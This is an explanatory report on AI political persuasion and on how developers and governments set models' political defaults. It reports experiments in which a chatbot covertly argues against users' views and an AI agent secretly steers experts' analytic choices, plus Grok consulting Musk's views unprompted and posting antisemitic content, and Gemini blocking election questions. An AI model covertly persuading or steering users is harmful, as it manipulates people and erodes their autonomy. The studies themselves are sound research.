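The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still shifted people's views by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for the debaters.

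The AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

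These AIs had instructions to persuade, so the 13 points show what is possible when a business or a campaign writes the instructions. They are not an estimate of a default's effect. Persuasiveness also varies by model. In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

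In everyday use, people have to come across the argument before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, and survey experiments guarantee the first. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did not. The researchers randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things for eight weeks:

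- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a support-or-oppose question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

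The covert chatbot's tiny effect is reassuring because it was designed to contradict the user, which made it more one-sided than a typical default. The most likely reason for the tiny effect is that people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy, which would also limit a default's influence on any one issue. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a general lean could show up in conversations about schools, crime, energy and many other topics.

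### From one user to an electorate

A one-point effect on each user could still matter if a great many people use the same model. For a rough calculation,

voters who change sides = voters × share who ask AI about the election × share of those whom it moves × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose that a default moves 1% of the people who consult it. This is an assumption, but it lies within the range that the experiment on unsteered chats could not exclude. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at anywhere from 8% to 40%, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Of a million voters:

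| Share who ask AI | Voters who change sides at first | If 15% of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 800 | 120 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 600 |

Each voter who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the total change ranges from 240 to 8,000 votes. A change of 8,000 votes would decide some close races, but 240 would decide hardly any.

The 15% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign would therefore affect the vote much more than one months earlier. People also return to the same chatbot,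 which might renew a fading effect, although eight weeks of repeated covert argument produced little cumulative change.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. Most models lean left on American questions, so their effects would mostly add up. But ChatGPT's memory slants its answers towards the user's own party, so the effects on the vote could cancel out almost completely while each party's supporters became a little surer of themselves. A developer would call this neutral in effect if it looked only at total support, but not if it cared about polarisation.

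Changing someone's survey answer also doesn't necessarily change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the dramatic results of experiments have not appeared in the real world. This is evidence against large effects but at most weak evidence against small ones, because a shift of a few hundred votes in a million could not be detected in an election result.

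### Decisions that people hand over

All of these experiments test for changes of opinion, but a default can also affect politics through work that people delegate. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at four points in the analysis and again for the recommendation.

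Participants went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

The researchers had assigned these leans, and the agent argued for them, so the 86% may be too high for an ordinary default. The sample was also small, and the choices were technical and not obviously partisan. But the participants were experts with the data in front of them, and many policy reports depend on choices like these, such as which years to compare or which costs to count. An official who asks an agent to evaluate a rent cap could get a different recommendation because of the agent's default, without changing their opinion of rent caps.

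## What developers and governments require of defaults

Developers publish rules for how their models should handle politics. Governments set their own rules, and can refuse to buy, or even to allow, models that break them. A developer's rules don't guarantee how its model will behave, because training often fails to produce the intended behavior. But they are some of the best evidence of what the developer wanted, and they let outsiders tell a mistake from a policy. For example, ChatGPT would break OpenAI's published rules if it declared that abortion should be legal. Without those rules, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had intended that answer.

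### OpenAI's "objective point of view"

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI counts hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics as forms of steering. By default, the model should also take an "objective point of view", and what this requires depends on the question:

- On whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the position with the strongest scientific support.
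- On whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- On whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that slavery is wrong.

Abortion most resembles euthanasia, so a model that follows the Spec would set out the law and the main arguments and give no verdict.

OpenAI explains the exception for slavery by calling slavery a fundamental violation of human rights. But many opponents of abortion think it violates a fundamental right to life, and many supporters of legal abortion think a ban violates a fundamental right of women. Both sides could accept OpenAI's rule and conclude that the model should agree with them. The difference between abortion and slavery seems to be that almost everyone now agrees about slavery. Consensus is a workable guide, but it ties the model to the moral views of its time, and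 by the same test slavery would have been an open question in much of the world in 1750.

OpenAI also tells the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This makes sense for fringe theories in science, but in a dispute over values it could give the majority more space. If 60% of a country supports legal abortion and 40% opposes it, a strictly proportional 200-word reply would give supporters 120 words and opponents 80, and the shares would be reversed in a country with the opposite majority. The balanced answers that did well with both sides in PARETO gave each side the same space. OpenAI may not intend strict proportionality, because its sample reply on taxing the wealthy has paragraphs of similar length for and against, although polls usually find that most Americans favour higher taxes on the rich.

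Some of OpenAI's other examples contain judgments that not everyone shares. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and mentions honouring history and the sacrifices behind American freedoms. OpenAI marks a reply that dwells on the country's failures towards marginalised communities as a violation. When a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved reply mentions human-rights criticisms. The difference may be justified because the first user wanted reassurance and the second wanted information, but a reader in Kabul might still notice that only the reply about the jirga includes criticism.

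TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticises an earlier version of the Spec on similar grounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks "Don't all lives matter?" The model agrees that they do, but adds that people who reject the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. Eric Hal Schwartz, who wrote the article, expects those people to resent the added context and everyone else to find it inadequate. He calls the choice of what to include an editorial decision, even when an algorithm makes it. That seems right, and it means OpenAI can't fully achieve its aim of imposing no "editorial stance". OpenAI can still select context fairly if it applies the same rule to both sides' slogans.

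The Spec's rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, a default that a hint can override. A business that builds a homework helper can therefore probably keep it away from politics without an explicit ban. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. This promise concerns intent, so it would not cover a political lean that training produces by accident. OpenAI's rules on adapting its products to particular places also make an exception for compliance with local law.

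OpenAI names "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as the values behind these rules. It doesn't want to judge morality on behalf of everyone who uses its models, so a user who asks for help starting a tobacco company should get a business plan without a lecture. Someone who thinks selling tobacco is seriously wrong would not see that response as neutral. Autonomy is also one side's main argument in the abortion debate, although a person can believe adults should form their own opinions without believing they should be free to end a pregnancy.

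OpenAI keeps revising the text, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters for questions such as "Why do abortions cause breast cancer?", where a reply that only balanced opinions would leave the false premise uncorrected.

### Anthropic's professional reticence

Askell and colleagues write in Claude's constitution that people across the political spectrum should "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. "Rightly" adds a requirement to maximum equal approval, because Claude must deserve the trust as well as win it. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should not volunteer its political opinions. It should also use neutral terms where possible, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

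Anthropic also trains Claude on a list of first-person character traits by rewarding responses that fit them. Under one trait, the model should discuss different perspectives on topics such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration without expressing an opinion. This is stricter than the constitution, which discourages only unsolicited opinions and so leaves room for Claude to give one when a user asks, "What do you personally think about abortion?"

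The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which Askell and colleagues define as giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Claude can still keep its opinion to itself, as long as it is open about withholding it. For example, it could say "I'd rather not take a side on this, but here is the best argument for each" instead of a vague answer like "It's a complex issue".

Anthropic also says Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. This trait is harder to reconcile with the rest, because Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to give the best case for most viewpoints, and its test of even-handedness includes requests for persuasive essays. A speechwriter for a campaign against abortion wants rhetoric that changes people's views, so whether Claude helps depends on what counts as "unduly".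 Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and says it revises them regularly.

A model can be only partly neutral in its wording on abortion. It can write "people who think abortion should be illegal" instead of "pro-life" or "anti-choice", and both sides could accept that phrase. But it still needs a word for what the pregnant woman is carrying, and neither "fetus" nor "unborn child" satisfies everyone.

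The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the traits follow current political demands in the United States, and cites one that includes respect for "traditional values and institutions". Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Anthropic published the list in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic says it has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024, and the same sentence also includes respect for progressive viewpoints. Even if Anthropic holds the principle sincerely, it may have chosen to publicize it when doing so was profitable.

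Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, they aim for judgments that a wide range of people can live with. Their unranked list of values for difficult requests includes both people's autonomy and the protection of vulnerable groups. Supporters of legal abortion can appeal to autonomy and opponents to protection, so the list doesn't settle the dispute.

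Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) examines the constitution from a human rights perspective, including what it loses by not naming rights explicitly. Naming them might better protect users against, say, a government that wants help with surveillance. It would help less on abortion, because people on both sides already argue in terms of rights.

Anthropic said before the 2026 midterms that it puts instructions on political neutrality into the system prompt for every conversation on its website. It publishes the main prompt for its apps, and a recent example is *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, reports that important parts remain unpublished, including the guidelines for web search and citations. His evidence is Claude's description of its own instructions, which could be inaccurate. If it is accurate, outsiders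 can't read some of the rules that matter most for election questions, where the slant of an answer may depend on which pages the model cites.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 shows how Anthropic applies its rule when its own interests are involved, in a notice about US export controls that affected access to its models. Willison quotes the instruction, which tells Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". Claude refers users to a linked statement for more information, and suggests Anthropic's site when it can't search the web. The instruction is even-handed about opinions, but it directs users to a company with a stake in the dispute.

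### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

xAI's clearest published statements on politics are Grok's system prompts, which ask for truth more than for balance. In 2025 the company changed them several times, sometimes by accident.

In February, users noticed that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed another unauthorised change, restored the old prompt, and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub.

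The changes in July were at least partly deliberate. An update instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" viewpoints as long as it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025). The same month, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler (PolitiFact). xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction that had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder, the replacement instruction was for Grok not to merely echo consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values", and always to assume bias in the media and on X.

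Publishing the prompts did not make the episode fully transparent. One of the instructions xAI blamed began "You tell it like it is", but Willison could not find it in the prompt history that xAI had published. Either that history or xAI's explanation was therefore incomplete.

Grok 4, released that month, followed the politics of its owner, Elon Musk, without any instruction to do so. When a user asked about US immigration policy, the model's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's views. The published prompt did not mention his opinions and, according to The Decoder, called for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders". xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), is that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis".

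Musk plausibly influenced Grok's defaults on purpose. He had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the July instruction to assume media bias matches that complaint, though Fortune notes that it was unclear whether he was driving the changes. Grok's search for his opinions shows that an owner's views can reach users even when nobody writes them into the prompt. By 2026, Grok's Swedish texts were more conservative than other models' on migration and crime, although it still leaned left on many American questions. This evidence doesn't show which stage of training or which instruction produced the later lean.

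The prompts can at least show how small an intervention may be. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that "a single sentence" can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Whoever controls a system prompt only needs to edit a file, whereas a newspaper owner who wanted a new editorial line would have to persuade or replace many journalists, some of whom would talk about it.

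A model following xAI's instructions on abortion could produce a fair survey of the arguments, because the instructions call for sources from all parties, but it could equally produce a verdict. Independent analysis can establish how many abortions a ban prevents, but it can't establish how much a fetus's life matters without relying on some value. A model that relies on its own "values" will use whatever values it acquired in training, and may present the result as a factual finding.

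The instruction to resist consensus creates a different risk on settled facts. xAI asks for politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, so a model should still reject the claim that abortion causes breast cancer, which lacks good evidence. But a model told to distrust the usual sources may be worse at identifying such claims as unsupported.

### Google and Meta

Google has a shorter public account of how the Gemini app should behave. It wants Gemini to follow the user's directions and not to express opinions or beliefs unless the user asks for them. On abortion, this leads to roughly the same reply as OpenAI's rule. Google has sometimes been more cautious in practice, and in 2024 it began to block many of Gemini's answers about elections and political figures. OpenAI would consider it a form of agenda to refuse a question only because the topic is sensitive. Anthropic had no public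 system prompt for Gemini to use in its 2025 comparison of models.

Meta stated its position most directly when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, saying it wanted the model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue, favour neither, and refuse less often. In its suggested system prompt, Meta told the model not to refuse political requests and to help users express their opinions. Llama should therefore present both sides when a user asks about abortion, but write a speech for one side if the user requests it.

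Meta reported as a success that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did, but nobody had shown that Grok, a rival's model, was neutral. Anthropic's test later ranked Llama 4 last of six models for even-handedness, so stating the goal of balance was evidently not enough to reach it. Meta did publish the model's parameters, which lets users retrain it if they object to its defaults.

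### What the policies have in common

| Developer | Reply to "Should abortion be legal?" if the model follows the policy | Main aim | Values it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Laws, norms and arguments, without a verdict | Neutrality, with pluralism through user choice | Autonomy, intellectual freedom, expert consensus, basic human rights |
| Anthropic | The main positions in neutral terms, without an opinion | Balance that people on each side can recognise as fair | Autonomy, honesty, professional restraint |
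| xAI | Views from all parties, possibly with a verdict | Truth as the developer sees it | Free speech, independent judgment, distrust of the media |
| Google | Several viewpoints, without an opinion unless the user asks | Neutrality, with pluralism through user choice | The user's authority, caution about elections |
| Meta | Both sides, without a refusal | Balance | Free speech, open debate |

These categories overlap. OpenAI also wants the truth on factual questions, and xAI has asked for sources from every side. But the difference in emphasis matters when experts agree and part of the public doesn't. On vaccines, OpenAI tells its model to emphasise the best-supported position, while xAI, in its July 2025 prompt, warned Grok against echoing consensus. Two models that gave the same balanced reply about abortion could therefore give different answers to a question that has a correct answer.

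Four of the five policies lead to much the same reply on abortion. This agreement is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because five American companies with overlapping customers and the same government could easily share a blind spot. All five assume that users should hear the arguments and decide for themselves. The strict Calvinist in Mill's example would reject that assumption, and so would a government that regards open political argument as a threat to public order.

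All of them also let someone else change the default, to varying degrees. Anthropic gives the example of a business that turns off balanced perspectives for debate practice. A debate student knows that the model is arguing one side, but a voter who uses the same model on a campaign's website may not, unless the campaign says so. The developer's neutrality policy then doesn't describe the model this voter is using.

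### The US order against "woke" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order bars the government from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In December, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turned the order into instructions for agencies. Both documents rest on two principles, which the memorandum sets out.

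The principle of *truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of *ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

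Neither sentence requires a model to be neutral in effect. The word "intentionally" makes the rule for developers mainly about what they intend. If a model leans left because of the text it was trained on, and nobody wanted it to, its developer has arguably not broken the rule, however large the lean. The rule also makes an exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user, so a developer could apparently build in a partisan judgment and comply by telling users about it.

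The order is much less neutral in its choice of examples. Trump's examples of DEI in AI include "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and he names no right-wing dogma. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, can also conflict. Suppose a federal analyst asks a model why employers call back some job applicants less often than others. Researchers have sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and many of these experiments found racial discrimination. Truth-seeking requires the model to report these findings, but its supplier might worry that an official would read the answer as a lecture on systemic racism.

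Trump's order includes a complaint about a model whose output opposed misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar question as a test case, with a demand for a "Yes" or "No" answer. The approved answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay. Few people on either side of the dispute about gender would disagree, so a developer can sometimes satisfy a political critic without taking a side.

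### Whom the rules bind and what suppliers must show

The rules bind federal agencies when they buy language models and affect developers through contracts. They don't apply to the version of ChatGPT that the public uses. Briefly's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that national security systems are exempt, though the White House encourages compliance, and that agencies should also apply the guidance to other generative tools, such as image generators.

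At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy and for model, system or data cards. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* says these cards should summarise the training process, known risks and their mitigations, and scores on standard tests. Companies closely involved in developing the model must provide more than resellers. Where practicable, agencies should protect trade secrets by not demanding a model's parameters.

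The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* summarises the memo as an instruction to measure political bias and disclose it. This would help a buyer, but the result depends on the test. GPT-5, for example, got contrasting results on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. If suppliers can choose the test, each has a reason to submit results from the one on which it does best, so an agency that wants to compare bids would have to run the same test on every supplier's model.

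The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and also directs them to review existing contracts and modify them where necessary, according to Government Executive (2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers guidance saying that agencies must enforce both principles when they procure language models. The policy has therefore reached the people who write contracts, but this doesn't show that any model has changed or that officials in different departments would judge the same answer alike. The memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

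The rules may still affect defaults outside government. Training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust the model that everyone uses. But it could instead set the default the government asked for in a system prompt for federal users, which would cost very little and leave the public default unchanged.

### China's rules on generated content

China regulates the content that models produce for the public, not just the models that the government buys. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The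 measures also contain rules that many governments would accept, such as a ban on discrimination and a requirement that companies take steps to make content more accurate.

A technical document from February 2024 set numerical standards for these duties. Developers must compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by having its model refuse everything political. The model has to answer questions on those subjects in a way that is acceptable to the state.

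These rules allow a wide range of answers on whether abortion should be legal, since that is not a major political conflict in China. Answers about forced abortions under the one-child policy would come much closer to what the rules prohibit. A truthful account could harm the state's image, so the rule on accuracy would conflict with the rule on political content.

The Chinese state announces which values a default must support, and companies have to show that their models comply before launch. Its policy doesn't aim at neutrality between political sides. The American government says its policy excludes ideology. That policy covers far fewer models and leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to customers other than the government, and suppliers can challenge it in independent courts. Despite these large differences, under both policies officials of the government in power decide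 which political content counts as a defect.

### The case for a government standard

Like any buyer, a government may specify what it is buying, and it has good reasons to want neutral tools. Civil servants in many democracies must serve whichever party wins. If an official uses a model to summarise 5,000 public comments on a proposed abortion rule, citizens on both sides have an interest in a fair summary, and they can't switch to a department that uses a different model. The case for neutrality is therefore stronger for government use than for a consumer chatbot.

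The market may not provide neutrality on its own. People in PARETO approved more of answers that took their side, so a developer could gain customers by building a model that sides with its users. A large buyer that demands test results gives developers a commercial reason to measure political balance, and the public can benefit if the results are published.

However, a government is a party to the disputes it wants a model to handle neutrally. A model may have to say whether the president's claim about inflation is true, or whether a new policy has worked. If the officials who buy the model can also decide that its answer shows "ideological dogma", the developer has a reason to soften every answer that might annoy them, even if they never make a threat. Crowell & Moring advise suppliers to study the new clauses to reduce the risk of losing a contract, and a cautious company could go further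 and train its models to avoid answers that officials might dislike.

Supporters of the order can reply that this power existed before 2025, when developers' choices also contained political judgments and voters could not remove the people who made them. This point about accountability is fair, but elections are a weak check on the details of a procurement rule, and the danger is that a government will use models to influence the next election. A later administration could also keep the memorandum's two principles, replace DEI with "anti-abortion extremism" as the leading example of dogma, and demand changes in the opposite direction.

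American law sets some limits on the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive funding, because the requirement reached beyond the programme being funded. By analogy, the government has a stronger claim to control the model used in its own offices than the one a company sells to the public. But the case concerned grants, not purchases, and a court would have little to strike down if a developer voluntarily changed its public model to stay on good terms with the government.

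A procedural standard would leave officials with less to decide. An agency could require suppliers to run matched requests from opposing sides, publish the full answers, and have people from several parties grade them. The rule would not list any doctrine as a defect, so a change of government would not reverse its meaning. Someone would still have to choose the questions and the parties, and officials could abuse that choice. But outsiders can spot a biased list of questions more easily than a biased private judgment that a model's answers sound ideological.
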